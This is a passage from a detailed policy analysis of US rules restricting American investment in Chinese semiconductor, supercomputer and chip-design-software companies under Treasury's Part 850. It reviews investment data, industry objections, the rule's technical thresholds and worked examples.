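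In a February 2023 study, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used the Crunchbase database to examine investment in Chinese AI companies. It found 401 deals with at least one American investor between 2015 and 2021, 17 per cent of all deals in such companies. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the money invested in Chinese AI companies. CSET could not tell how much of the $40.2 billion came from American investors. If an American fund contributed $5 million to a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million.

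CSET's total counts whole funding rounds, including any money from non-American investors. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts American funding of Chinese AI companies at $40.29 billion from 2015 to 2023. That is almost the same as CSET's total, but it covers 760 deals instead of 401. If CNAS's figure also counts whole rounds, American investors contributed less than $40.29 billion. The commentary also mentions 58 deals in China's chip industry between 2017 and 2020 that involved American firms.

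Bauerle Danzman provides more evidence on chips, drawn from PitchBook, a database that covers mergers, private equity and venture capital. She found that American participation in the technologies closest to the order was small, came almost entirely through venture capital and was almost entirely in semiconductor companies. All the other technologies she tracked received only about $700 million in 2020. This is compatible with CSET's much larger total, because her AI categories were narrow (generative AI and swarms, for example) and CSET counted AI companies in general.

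Bauerle Danzman also concludes that Americans supply more than half of all foreign direct investment in China. But her charts leave out greenfield investment, such as new factories, and Rhodium Group found that American and European direct investment in China were nearly equal. Her conclusion is more plausible for venture capital, which matters most here.

The House Select Committee on the CCP studied five American venture capital firms (GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden), obtaining documents from all of them and interviewing executives at several. It found that the five had invested more than $1 billion in more than 150 Chinese chip companies, with the first investment in SMIC dating from 2001. About $189 million went to companies that the committee linked to the Chinese military or considered a security concern for other reasons.

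The committee rightly says that five firms are only part of the market, and some of them withheld information. GSR, for example, declined to give exact amounts for some companies, citing Chinese privacy rules. But the count may also overstate the American contribution, because it includes the firms' funds in renminbi, the Chinese currency. The committee included these because the same partners often managed both the renminbi and dollar funds. Some of the renminbi funds may have held no American money, and Sequoia said its own held none.

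Walden dominates the committee's chip figures. It made about 140 chip investments but reported most of the amounts as ranges, so the committee could only put the total between $833 million and $2.2 billion. Even the higher figure is modest for an industry in which a single advanced factory costs several billion dollars. By the committee's figures, China had 22,800 registered chip companies in 2020, so the roughly 150 companies in its count were well under 1 per cent of the total, although they included some of the most important.

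These counts do not measure advice or introductions, the benefits the official argument depends on. For example, a director's good advice to SMIC over seventeen years would not appear in a dollar total. The committee published its findings six months after the order, and Bauerle Danzman testified three months after that, so neither could have influenced Biden's decision. In a study published before the order, CSET urged the government to understand the investments fully before regulating them and to start with a pilot programme to collect data.

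### Would Chinese companies miss American investors?

China has ample capital of its own. In CSET's data, Chinese investors acting alone made 92 per cent of the AI deals in which no American took part. Bauerle Danzman puts the value of stock markets outside the United States at about $62.8 trillion, so a Chinese company that loses a passive American shareholder can probably find another investor. She therefore supports controls on active investors but would require a stronger case for controls on passive ones.

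The outline followed the same reasoning. The Treasury considered exempting purchases of publicly traded shares, but not if the buyer got a board seat or a say in the company's strategy. It also considered exempting passive investors in venture funds only below a certain size, on the theory that a large institution lends a company prestige just by investing in it.

But if investors' help matters more than their money, a rule on investment controls that help only indirectly. The outline did not cover intellectual property licences, ordinary contracts or research collaboration between universities, unless someone used them for evasion. An American consultant who bought no shares could apparently sell a chip company the same advice an investor would give. Bauerle Danzman expected some investors to switch to consulting or lending. She also warned that influence in China often works informally,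 so a test based on legal rights could miss it. She wanted the rule to include a direct test of whether an investor took part in important decisions or provided management expertise.

Another objection was that the investment was already disappearing. By Rhodium Group's count, American venture capital in China fell 91 per cent, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022. A handful of very large deals had inflated the 2018 figure, but the trend was clear. The investors who remained increasingly avoided semiconductors and quantum computing in favour of biotechnology and consumer companies. Bauerle Danzman warned against "a costly and burdensome regulatory process to address a tiny concern".

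Supporters of the rule could answer that the decline might not last. Rhodium attributes it largely to political tension and regulatory scrutiny, so the money could return if relations improved. Some American money also stayed in China. Sequoia and GGV announced in 2023 that they would separate their Chinese businesses, but Americans were still the largest source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese arm that year, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Bauerle Danzman also acknowledges that a small sum can matter if it reaches an important company early. Still, the decline limits how much benefit or harm either side can attribute to the rule, since few people still want to make the investments it bans.

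### The case against acting alone

If the United States alone restricts investment, investors from allied countries can take the Americans' place. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, made this its main objection in its comments on the Treasury's draft rule. Its members earn more than a third of their revenue in China, so they have a direct interest in the outcome.

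The association claimed that investors from other countries were already replacing Americans in China. It wrote that American direct investment and venture capital there had fallen by nearly 52 per cent from 2022 to 2023, while European investment had grown by 92.2 per cent in 2022. These figures do not support the claim. They refer to different years, and the European increase followed several years of decline. They also appear to measure different things. The association's source for the American figure is an S&P Global article whose headline is about funding rounds with American backers, while its source for the European figure is direct investment data from China's Ministry of Commerce. A car factory would count in the ministry's data but would not normally appear among funding rounds. As worded, both figures cover every sector, so they do not show how investment in chips changed.

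The association's individual examples are more relevant. It cites Bosch's investment in Cambricon SingGo, the car-chip subsidiary of the AI chip designer Cambricon, and a joint venture between Volkswagen and Horizon Robotics, which designs AI chips for cars. These deals show that European companies were willing to fund Chinese chip designers. But both deals predate Part 850, and Horizon also had American backers, including GSR. The Europeans were investing in the same companies as the Americans, which does not prove that they would replace American investors.

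The association also made arguments that do not depend on these figures. It said American chipmakers would lose sales and partnerships in China to competitors whose governments had no such rule, while Chinese companies would get money and expertise elsewhere. Lower revenue would leave the American companies less to spend on research. As allied companies built closer ties with China, their governments would find it harder to adopt similar rules later, and Beijing could play the allies off against one another. The draft rule let the Treasury exempt some deals in countries that dealt with the problem themselves, but the association doubted that enough companies would benefit to persuade any government to adopt similar rules.

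The strength of this argument depends on the type of investment. A foreign carmaker or chip manufacturer can build a factory in China about as well as an American one. An investor like Tan, with his contacts in Silicon Valley, may be harder to replace, especially if Bauerle Danzman is right that Americans provide most of the foreign venture capital. She also expected a rule limited to national security to attract allies more easily than one with economic aims. G7 leaders accepted in May 2023 that targeted outbound measures could be legitimate, but a year later, according to the association, the European Union was still only studying the question.

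### Why the Treasury chose two tiers

A "reverse CFIUS" would have let officials examine each outbound deal before it went ahead. Bauerle Danzman argues that this approach works better for inbound deals. CFIUS reviews investments in American companies, which the government can learn a great deal about, but an outbound review would concern Chinese companies that need not answer its questions. She adds that the government has more leverage over a foreigner who wants to do business in the United States than over a company operating in China. She preferred fixed rules, which would let investors know in advance what was allowed.

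Others wanted a list of named companies. Lists are simple for investors to use, and financial sanctions on a listed company can also deter investors from other countries. But the government must gather evidence against each company and defend the listing in court if the company sues. Bauerle Danzman also feared that heavy use of sanctions would encourage other countries to avoid the dollar. Above all, a list works badly for a start-up that has not yet done anything to justify a listing. The House Select Committee on the CCP similarly argued that some companies become military suppliers only as they grow, and it recommended restrictions by sector in addition to a ban on investment in blacklisted companies.

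Biden's order banned investments based on the technology involved and required reporting that would supply the missing data. Biden told the Treasury to consider, within a year of the regulations taking effect, whether to add or remove technologies, and to report to him on investment trends at least once a year. Rhodium Group expected the order's scope to grow as a result.

Without case-by-case review, the technical definitions became more important. An official reviewing a deal can weigh a company's products, customers and military ties together, but a fixed rule has to distinguish dangerous chip companies from harmless ones in advance, in terms an investor's lawyer can apply.

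### What the August 2023 outline proposed for chips

The Treasury Department proposed to sort investments in chip companies by the work that the Chinese company did, as follows.

| The company's work | Investment banned | Investment to be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Chips above the limits in ECCN 3A090; chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below | All other chips |
| Fabricating chips | Logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm or less; NAND with 128 layers or more; DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less; chips made from gallium compounds; chips with graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below | All other chips |
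| Packaging chips | Three-dimensional packaging with silicon vias or through-mould vias | All other chips |
| Developing or producing EDA software or front-end manufacturing equipment | Software exclusively for chip design; equipment exclusively for volume fabrication | None |
| Installing or selling supercomputers | At least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | None |

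The outline took its limits for ordinary logic and memory chips from the 2022 export controls, but added several technologies. Chips that work at 4.5 kelvin, just above the boiling point of liquid helium, are useful for controlling quantum computers. Gallium compounds are important for military radar but also common in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, and the outline had no performance limit to separate the two uses. An American could therefore have invested in a Chinese maker of 28-nanometre processors and reported the deal afterwards, but not in one that made amplifier chips for cheap phones.

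The wording for logic chips left unclear which fully depleted silicon-on-insulator (FDSOI) chips the ban would cover. In these chips, the transistors sit in a very thin film of silicon above an insulating layer. The Treasury named FDSOI chips as an example of what the ban would cover, but their transistors are normally planar and foundries sell the chips mostly at 28 and 22 nanometres, so most meet neither the shape criterion nor the node criterion. An investor could not tell whether the Treasury meant to cover all FDSOI chips or only those at 16/14 nanometres or less.

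The Treasury was unsure how to distinguish a supercomputer from a large data centre, and it asked commenters how to do it. The volume limit of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) was meant to single out machines whose processors sit close together and exchange data quickly. But by Nvidia's figures, about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, and they fit easily into that space.

No performance limit applied to design software or manufacturing equipment. Rhodium Group suggested that the Treasury might also want to keep American money from helping China expand its production of older-generation chips.

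For AI chips, the outline gave no numbers and referred to 3A090 instead. In August 2023 that entry still had its bandwidth condition, so an American would only have had to report an investment in a Chinese company that designed a chip like Nvidia's H800, which was fast but had a slower link. After BIS dropped the condition in October, the same wording would have banned that investment.

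## The 2024 rule: which chip investments are banned and which must be reported

The Treasury expanded its outline into a full draft rule in June 2024, took comments until 4 August and issued the final text of Part 850 in October. It received more than 40 letters and changed a good deal in response, but mostly in the provisions on deals rather than chips. For example, it exempted shares that a Chinese company gives its American employees as pay. It also let investors ignore contributions under $50,000 when adding up several Chinese companies' shares of a parent's finances for the 50 per cent test. In the law firm WilmerHale's comparison of the draft and final texts, the chip entries differ only in the line that introduces the fabrication ban, a change the Treasury calls a technical edit.

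The larger changes came earlier, between the outline and the draft. The draft changed the design ban to refer to 3A090.a, the upper of the two tiers BIS created in October 2023, and expanded the packaging ban from certain kinds of 3D assembly to 2.5D and 3D assembly in general. Part 850 sorts chip work as follows.

| The Chinese company's work | Investment banned | Investment to be reported |
|---|---|---|
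| Designing chips | Chips at or above the performance limits of ECCN 3A090.a; chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below | All other chips |
| Fabricating chips | Logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm or less; NAND with 128 layers or more; DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less; chips made from gallium compounds; chips with graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below | All other chips |
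| Packaging chips | Any chip, if the company uses advanced packaging | All other packaging |
| Developing or producing EDA software | All software for designing chips or advanced packaging | None |
| Developing or producing manufacturing equipment | Front-end equipment for volume fabrication; equipment for volume advanced packaging; anything designed only for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
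| Developing, producing, selling or installing supercomputers | At least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | None |

Where the last column has "None", investments in work outside the ban don't have to be reported. For example, an American may fund a Chinese company that builds 50-petaflop machines without telling the Treasury, as long as the company does no other listed work.

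### Design

Investments in chip design are banned only on the grounds of the chip's computing performance or its ability to operate at extremely low temperatures, regardless of its technology node or material. In May 2025, Xiaomi announced the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes for it at 3 nanometres. Investing in a company that fabricated such a chip in China would clearly be banned, but investing in one that designs it is only notifiable, because a phone processor's TPP is far below the 1,600 at which 3A090.a begins. Investing in a company that designs gallium radar amplifiers for another company to manufacture is also only notifiable.

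BIS's lower tier, 3A090.b, doesn't affect investors. An American may buy a stake in a Chinese company whose best chip matches Nvidia's H20, as long as the company isn't designing anything faster, but must report the purchase afterwards.

The Treasury Department declined a commenter's request to define "design" in connection with AI systems. It pointed to the word's plain English meaning, which it took to include conceiving, defining or planning a system for a particular function, and added that the application could vary with the technology. Engineers plan a chip long before they draw any circuits, so a start-up with an architecture study but no layout is probably designing already. However, the company must do the work itself. The Treasury told another commenter that owning intellectual property or directing other companies' work does not count unless it meets the description in the list.

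### Amendments and exclusions in 3A090.a

The Treasury did not explain whether the design ban changes when BIS amends 3A090.a, or whether the exclusions in that entry protect a Chinese designer's investors, but the wording of Part 850 answers both questions fairly well.

The better reading is that the design ban follows 3A090.a as BIS amends it. The ban covers a chip that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters in" 3A090.a, and it cites the entry's place in the federal code without giving a date. Part 850 cites the Entity List in the same way, and nobody would read that citation as fixed in 2024, since BIS adds companies to the list several times a year. In introducing the draft, the Treasury Department described the limits as thresholds "identified by" BIS. The argument for the opposite reading comes from *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court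 described a convention that a statute citing another by section number adopts it as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. But that convention concerns statutes, and it gives way to context.

BIS can therefore widen or narrow an investment ban by changing an export rule. The change would affect only later deals, because investors classify a company at the time of the transaction. Changes to BIS's rules don't alter the fabrication limits, because the Treasury copied the numbers into Part 850 instead of referring to those rules. In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch test for DRAM in its own definition of advanced chips with tests of cell size and memory density, but the half-pitch test stayed in Part 850.

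The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts slower chips not meant for data centres, including Nvidia's RTX 4070, a graphics card for games. The card uses the same die as the L4 data-centre chip, and its TPP of about 1,866 and performance density of about 6.3 would otherwise put it in 3A090.a.

A Chinese company that designed an equivalent gaming chip would probably not get the same benefit under Part 850. That rule asks whether the chip meets the "performance parameters" of 3A090.a, not whether BIS would classify it there, and a chip's intended market is not a measure of performance. *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a chart by the law firm Pillsbury, repeats the phrase word for word. BIS's notes on how to calculate TPP and performance density must apply, because the parameters mean nothing without them, but the exclusion for chips meant for other markets does not fit the phrase.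 The Treasury said that its thresholds might differ from those of the export rules because the two programmes have different aims, though one can object that it had no evident reason to ban investment in gaming chips that BIS lets Nvidia sell in China. A careful investor will still assume that the exclusion does not apply.

The Federal Register (2025) records that BIS added a note to 3A090.a on 16 January 2025, two weeks after Part 850 took effect. Under this note, BIS presumes that a logic chip made with non-planar transistors, or at 16/14 nanometres or less, belongs in 3A090.a until the supplier shows otherwise. The presumption does not carry over to investments because, like a chip's market, it is not a performance parameter. An investor can therefore still rely on the chip's actual figures. If the presumption did carry over, investments in nearly every Chinese designer of modern phone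 or car chips would be presumed banned.

### Fabrication

The Treasury did not give a separate reason for banning each class of chip fabrication, so readers have to infer the reasons from how the chips are used and from the export rules from which it took some of the limits.

- **Advanced logic.** AI processors and the computers that simulate weapons depend on these chips, which was BIS's argument for the same limit in 2022.
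- **Advanced NAND and DRAM.** Large computers need somewhere to store data and a fast way to feed them to the processor.
- **Gallium compounds.** Chips made from gallium nitride can handle high voltages at high frequencies, which gives radars and jammers more power in less space. Satellite links use them too.
- **Graphene and carbon nanotubes.** Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and a nanotube is such a sheet rolled up. Both might one day make faster or more efficient transistors than silicon does. Hardly anyone sells such chips, so the ban mainly concerns young companies, which the Treasury thinks gain most from an investor's help.
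- **Chips for 4.5 kelvin or below.** Engineers want control circuits that can sit beside the processor of a quantum computer inside its refrigerator. This is the only class that is banned for designers and fabricators alike.

The memory limits became outdated quickly. SK Hynix, of South Korea, began mass production of 321-layer NAND in November 2024, so a factory at the 128-layer limit was already far behind the leaders when Part 850 took effect. Any company building a competitive NAND factory in China will exceed the limit, even if all its chips go into memory cards.

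The Treasury also kept the outline's unclear mention of FDSOI chips, most of which meet neither criterion for advanced logic. The final text introduces them with "including", which under the rule's own definition means "including but not limited to". This suggests that FDSOI chips are an example of the banned class. A planar 22-nanometre chip doesn't belong to that class, so only FDSOI chips at 16/14 nanometres or less should count. But this reading makes the mention of FDSOI redundant, and courts prefer readings that give every phrase some effect. An American who wants to invest in a 22-nanometre FDSOI factory in China would be wise to ask the Treasury first.

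Part 850 also doesn't define "integrated circuit", although all its entries for designing, fabricating and packaging apply to integrated circuits. The term ordinarily means several devices combined on one piece of semiconductor. Many gallium nitride factories make single transistors for phone chargers, and others make light-emitting diodes from gallium compounds. These factories "fabricate" in the sense of Part 850, because they form devices on a wafer, but the devices are not integrated circuits in the ordinary sense. If that sense applies, investing in these factories is neither banned nor notifiable. Investing in a factory that put the transistor and its control circuit on one piece of gallium nitride would be banned.

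Commenters asked the Treasury to require reports on investments in advanced chips instead of banning them. One argued that a ban could stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains by investing in non-American companies that also operate in China. The Treasury replied that it had chosen the criteria to match the threat and that investors could apply for a national interest exemption. The exemption only weakly answers the objection, because the Treasury expects to grant it only in exceptional circumstances. The Treasury also refused a request to separate civilian from military chips. Most of these chips would be hard to separate this way, because civilian and military servers can use the same processor. The case for a distinction is stronger for gallium amplifiers, which makers could sort by power and frequency.

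### Packaging

Part 850 defines advanced packaging as packaging that supports 2.5D or 3D assembly, for instance by attaching dies or wafers directly to one another with through-silicon vias or bonding. The definition applies to chips of any generation. Many phone cameras, for example, contain a light sensor bonded to an older-generation logic chip. The rule bans investment in a Chinese company that does this bonding for others, just as it bans investment in one that joins memory stacks to AI processors.

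The definition leaves open whether the ban covers old dies stacked and joined with ordinary wires, which NIST allows to count as legacy chips under the CHIPS Act. A wired stack is three-dimensional, but the examples in the definition all involve closer connections, and the list ends with "other advanced methods and materials". Investments in wired stacks are therefore probably not banned and only have to be reported. The Treasury Department reports no substantive comments on the definition, although an investor who misreads it could make an illegal investment.

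### Supercomputers

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second with decimal numbers. The ban covers companies that work on a supercomputer "enabled by advanced integrated circuits" whose theoretical capacity reaches the limits in the table above. These limits come from BIS's October 2022 definition of a supercomputer. BIS explained there that 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks six and a half feet high.

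Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic for work such as simulating explosions, where small errors build up. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, which the limit doesn't count. By Nvidia's figures, a thousand H100s reach nearly 1,000 petaflops at 16 bits but only about 67 at 64 or 32 bits, so a company that installs them stays outside the ban.

This is the only chip entry that uses the verbs "sells" and "installs". It covers a Chinese company that buys processors abroad and assembles them into a supercomputer, even if the company designs and fabricates no chips. Read literally, it also covers a cloud company that installs a machine for its own use. A company that only rents time on someone else's machine does none of the listed activities.

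The Treasury asked in July 2024 whether the supercomputer entry needed adjusting, but it kept the draft's wording. One commenter proposed a separate ban for computing clusters that can train the most powerful AI systems, defined by their total capacity and by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The Treasury liked the idea but wanted more time, partly to avoid harming clusters for ordinary commercial use. This answer is hard to reconcile with the supercomputer entry, because a commercial cluster of 1,500 H100s already meets its numerical thresholds. Perhaps the Treasury thinks that a data centre full of AI processors is not a supercomputer in the usual sense. Part 850 does not define the word, so an investor in a Chinese data centre builder has only the thresholds to go by.

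### Older-generation chips

The notifiable class has no lower technological limit. A Chinese factory that makes 180-nanometre chips for electric toothbrushes is a covered foreign person, and an American who buys private shares in it must send the Treasury details of the deal, the company and its technology. The CHIPS Act gives companies that make legacy chips some freedom to expand in China, while Part 850 exempts investments in such companies from the ban but still requires investors to report them.

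Several commenters found the reporting duty too broad. They said that chips from mature nodes are widely available and pose little risk, and suggested that the duty cover only chips that the export rules control. One warned that a company might divert effort from research to compliance. Others wanted no reporting duty at all. The Treasury Department answered that even older chips can help a country of concern advance its military and surveillance technology. It added that an investor's help is especially useful in the chip industry, where development and manufacturing are complex and expensive to scale up.

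The Treasury's claim about risk is plausible but very general. The Treasury argues more convincingly that it needed information about American investment in Chinese chips of every kind. Reports limited to export-controlled chips would have covered few investments beyond those already banned, and officials would have learned little about the rest of the industry.

A narrower reporting duty would also have saved investors less work than the commenters implied. An investor would still have to find out what a Chinese chip company does to rule out a ban, and that inquiry takes most of the effort. Reporting adds a form to fill in, which is a real burden for a fund with many small holdings, particularly since the Treasury refused to exempt later funding rounds in the same company.

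### Government lists

A notifiable investment becomes a prohibited one if the Chinese company is in any of the following groups:

- companies on BIS's Entity List or its Military End User List, which restrict exports to them
- organisations that meet BIS's definition of a military-intelligence end user
- people and companies whose property the Treasury has frozen under its sanctions, and companies in which they own at least half
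- companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial firms, whose publicly traded shares Americans may not buy
- groups that the State Department has designated as foreign terrorist organisations

The company must still do some of the work the rule lists in chips, quantum technology or AI, but any of that work is enough. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so an American could not fund it privately even if it closed its advanced lines and made only 180-nanometre chips. Walden bought shares in SJSemi a year after SJSemi was added to the Entity List. That purchase would now be illegal whatever kind of packaging SJSemi did.

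The Treasury Department reasons that another part of the government has already found each of these companies to be a threat, so giving them American money and advice would be dangerous even if their chips are ordinary. Commenters objected that the provision duplicates existing bans and conflicts with the policies behind the other lists. It does duplicate bans on companies under full sanctions, with which Americans can hardly do business anyway, but not the Entity List, which restricts exports rather than investment. The objection about policy is stronger, because BIS may list a company to stop one kind of shipment and still grant licences for others, while under Part 850 the listing leads to a ban on nearly all private investment in a chip company.

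The ownership rule applies only to the sanctions list. If BIS has put a parent company on the Entity List but not its chip subsidiary, the subsidiary is not "included on" the list, and an investment in it may only have to be reported. The Treasury refused to draw up its own list to settle such cases because it thought a list would miss young companies and others would reorganise to get off it.

Under the 50 per cent test, a ban can also apply to a company that does no chip work itself. The paragraph that extends the ban to such companies refers only to the technical bans, so a company apparently does not fall under a ban just because it earns most of its money from a maker of ordinary chips on the Entity List.

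### Three invented companies

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to buy a tenth of a private company headquartered in China. The fund is a US person, the purchase is a covered transaction, and the company has the required tie to China. The fund still has to classify the company's work and check the government lists.

**A designer of data-centre AI chips** in Beijing sells a processor that performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,000. Its die has an area of 800 square millimetres, all made with non-planar transistors, so the performance density is 5. Neither figure reaches the limits of 3A090.a, so the investment would be notifiable on the basis of this chip alone. The fund's lawyers then learn that the company is designing a successor that performs 400 trillion operations a second, with a TPP of 6,400, which is above the limit. The investment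 is therefore prohibited, even though the first sample is a year away. Few AI chip companies can attract investors without a faster product in preparation, so the ban will apply to many whose current chips are below the limits. The fund does not need to check the government lists, because they can only make the result stricter.

**A designer of 28-nanometre microcontrollers.** A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip that runs a machine such as a washing machine. This Shenzhen company designs microcontrollers, and SMIC makes them. A microcontroller that does 200 million 32-bit multiply-accumulates a second has a TPP of about 0.013, and the chips work at normal temperatures, so the design ban does not apply. The 28-nanometre node doesn't affect this, because the node matters only for fabricators. SMIC's place on the Entity List doesn't matter either, because the fund is investing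 in the designer, not in SMIC. If the designer itself is on none of the lists, the fund may buy its shares but must report the purchase within 30 days of completion. If BIS adds the designer to the Entity List the day before completion, the deal is prohibited. If BIS adds it a month after completion, the fund can keep its shares but cannot buy more in the next private round.

**A packaging firm adding a 2.5D line.** The firm, near Shanghai, mounts simple chips on metal frames and seals them in plastic, which is notifiable work. It now plans a line that will place processors and memory side by side on a silicon base. The answer depends on how far the plan has got and what the money is for:

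| Situation at the time of the deal | Result |
|---|---|
| The firm has discussed the line but has no definite plan, and the money is for its existing work | Notifiable |
| The firm is raising the money to build the line | Prohibited |
| The line is assembling trial products but has no customers | Prohibited |
| The line supplies one small customer and the rest of the firm does ordinary packaging | Prohibited |

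The ban applies to investing in a company that is raising money to start a packaging line, because the rule covers companies that seek capital specifically to start a listed activity. A trial run on the line counts as packaging because the definition covers assembly and does not mention sales. A company with only one small customer is also covered because the Treasury set no minimum amount of activity.

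The form of the investment also matters. If the fund bought ordinary shares before the firm had any plans for the 2.5D line, it need not sell them when the line opens. If it bought a convertible loan in 2025, it may keep the loan but may not convert it into shares once the line is running, because the Treasury treats the conversion as a separate transaction and reassesses the company on that date.

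## How chip design software and manufacturing tools are treated, 2022 to 2025

Part 850 sets performance limits for chips but not for the software and machines used to design and make them. An American may not invest in a private Chinese company that develops chip design software, even if the company's customers make only simple chips, such as those in kettle timers. The rule treats makers of chip manufacturing machines in nearly the same way. Neither group has a tier for investments that are allowed but must be reported.

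### What design software does

A chip design begins as text in a language such as Verilog. The text might describe a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers every clock cycle. Engineers run this description in a simulator and correct it until the circuit behaves as they want.

Next, a synthesis program translates the description into a network of logic gates, chosen from a library that lists each gate's size, speed and power consumption. There are usually several ways to build the same function, and a fast adder needs more area and power than a slow one, so the program tries to balance speed, area and power across the whole chip. Layout programs then have to solve placement, routing and timing together, because moving a gate changes the length of its wires and so the time signals take. The result is a file of geometric shapes, from which a mask maker produces the stencils for lithography.

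Software checks the design throughout this process. One kind of program proves mathematically that the gates compute the same function as the text, and another checks that the layout follows the foundry's rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. Sign-off is the last round of checks before the design goes to the foundry. In a chip that runs at one gigahertz, a signal typically has a nanosecond to get from one storage element to the next. Sign-off software must confirm that signals arrive in time on millions of paths, at high and low temperatures and voltages. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and a company that misses an error may have to buy another set.

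Three suppliers have about three quarters of world sales of chip design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. Mistakes are expensive, so designers are reluctant to try an unproven program. Foundries also work with the big suppliers for years before a new node opens and certify their programs for it, while a newcomer may not see the foundry's data until much later. Synopsys and Cadence each spend roughly a third of their revenue on research, and both have bought many of the start-ups that might have become rivals.

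China's largest developer of chip design software, Empyrean, grew out of Panda, a state software project that began in the 1980s. It offers a complete set of tools for designing analogue chips and display panels, but its tools cover only some of the steps in designing large digital chips. Primarius specialises in modelling transistors and simulating circuits, while X-Epic and UniVista specialise in verification. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. American investors have put some money into the field. Intel's venture capital arm, for example, backed Primarius before it listed in Shanghai in 2021.

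### From one transistor type to all chips

The first American control aimed specifically at advanced chip design software was much narrower than Part 850. In August 2022 BIS introduced ECCN 3D006, following a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. The entry covers software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, if it turns a circuit description into a layout or optimises power or timing. Samsung had begun making such chips only that June, and no Chinese foundry made them.

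Software companies struggled to apply the phrase "specially designed" to programs that handle several kinds of transistor. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022), Synopsys asked BIS to confirm that two exemptions in its general definition of the phrase could release EDA software from the control. Broadly, one exemption covers software that does the same job as an uncontrolled product, and the other covers software developed for both controlled and uncontrolled uses. A program for both FinFET and gate-all-around chips might qualify for the second exemption, in which case the control would cover very little.

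When the Treasury Department (2023) published its outline a year later, it listed design software among "technologies that enable advanced integrated circuits". But the entry covered any EDA software "designed to be exclusively used for integrated circuit design", not only software for advanced chips. The Treasury asked the public whether to borrow a definition from the export controls or limit the entry to software for FinFET or gate-all-around chips, but it adopted neither option.

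In the 2024 draft, the Treasury Department dropped the outline's word "exclusively" and added software for designing advanced packaging. It gave no reason for either change, but the first closed a loophole that could have let a developer escape the ban by adding a function for circuit boards. WilmerHale's comparison shows no change to the entry between the draft and the final text.

| Date | Measure | Design software covered |
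|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Export control, ECCN 3D006 | Specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors |
| August 2023 | Treasury outline | Designed to be used exclusively for chip design |
| June 2024 | Treasury draft | For designing any chip or advanced packaging |
| October 2024 | Part 850, final text | As in the draft |
| December 2024 | Additional export controls | Includes software for chips made by multi-patterning |
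| May to July 2025 | BIS letters to suppliers | Nearly all EDA software going to China |

### Arguments over the flat ban

The Treasury Department never explained why it banned investment in all developers of electronic design automation (EDA) software. It came closest in its replies to comments on the final rule, where it wrote that it might have to restrict technologies "upstream of" those that need an export licence. This explains why an investment rule might cover design software, but not why it should cover software for old chips.

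The best technical argument for a ban with no node threshold is that one program can serve many generations of chips. A placement program reads the foundry's files for a particular node and works within the limits they set. Supporting each new node's added requirements takes years of work, but much of the mathematics carries over. A company with a good placement program for 28 nanometres has solved many of the problems it would face at 7. If the ban began at a certain node, Americans could fund and advise the company until it reached that node, and it would keep what it had learned.

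But chip designers also learn on old nodes, and Part 850 lets Americans invest in those designers as long as they report the investment. The stricter treatment of software makes more sense given how many companies a successful developer would help. A good Chinese alternative to Synopsys's software would be useful to every chip designer in China, including those on the Entity List that can't legally buy the American product.

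The industry wanted a narrower entry. *SIA Comments on ANPRM* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association's reply to the outline, asked the Treasury to cover only source code for chip design tools, consistent with ECCN 3D006. The group pointed out that EDA includes programs for designing circuit boards, the packages around chips and the chips themselves, and that a loose definition could cover all of them. Source code is the version of a program that its developers can read and edit. Software companies guard it closely and give customers a version that only a computer can read.

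The Treasury partly addressed the first point in its final wording, which excludes software for circuit boards and ordinary packages but covers software for advanced packaging. Limiting the entry to source code would have made little difference, because any company that develops EDA software has source code, and companies that only resell finished programs are already excluded because they don't develop them. Limiting it to gate-all-around software would have changed much more. Americans could have invested freely in most Chinese EDA companies, because no Chinese foundry was making such chips.

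A year later, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on NPRM* (2024) repeated that the ban went beyond the export controls. It also warned that restricting "enabling" technologies would speed up the "design-out" of American products, meaning that foreign customers would redesign their products to avoid them. The association had earlier cited a 2014 BIS survey, which found that export rules on satellites encouraged foreign companies to avoid American parts.

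The satellite example is weak evidence about investment rules, though it is good evidence about export controls. A Chinese chip designer that loses access to Synopsys must look for a replacement. A ban on buying shares in X-Epic takes no American product off the market. If it has any effect, it leaves X-Epic, a Synopsys competitor, with less money. The Semiconductor Industry Association also feared that American suppliers would lose legitimate exports to China, but Part 850 does not regulate those exports.

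The stronger objection is that the Treasury gave up a chance to learn which developers of older tools were attracting American money. It could have used two tiers, as it does for chips, banning investment in developers of software that supports FinFETs or newer transistors and requiring investors to report deals with other developers. Officials could then have tightened the limit if the developers of older tools advanced. A flat ban does spare investors from working out which transistor generations a program supports, which is a real advantage when the company is young and its product unfinished.

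### Which companies develop EDA software?

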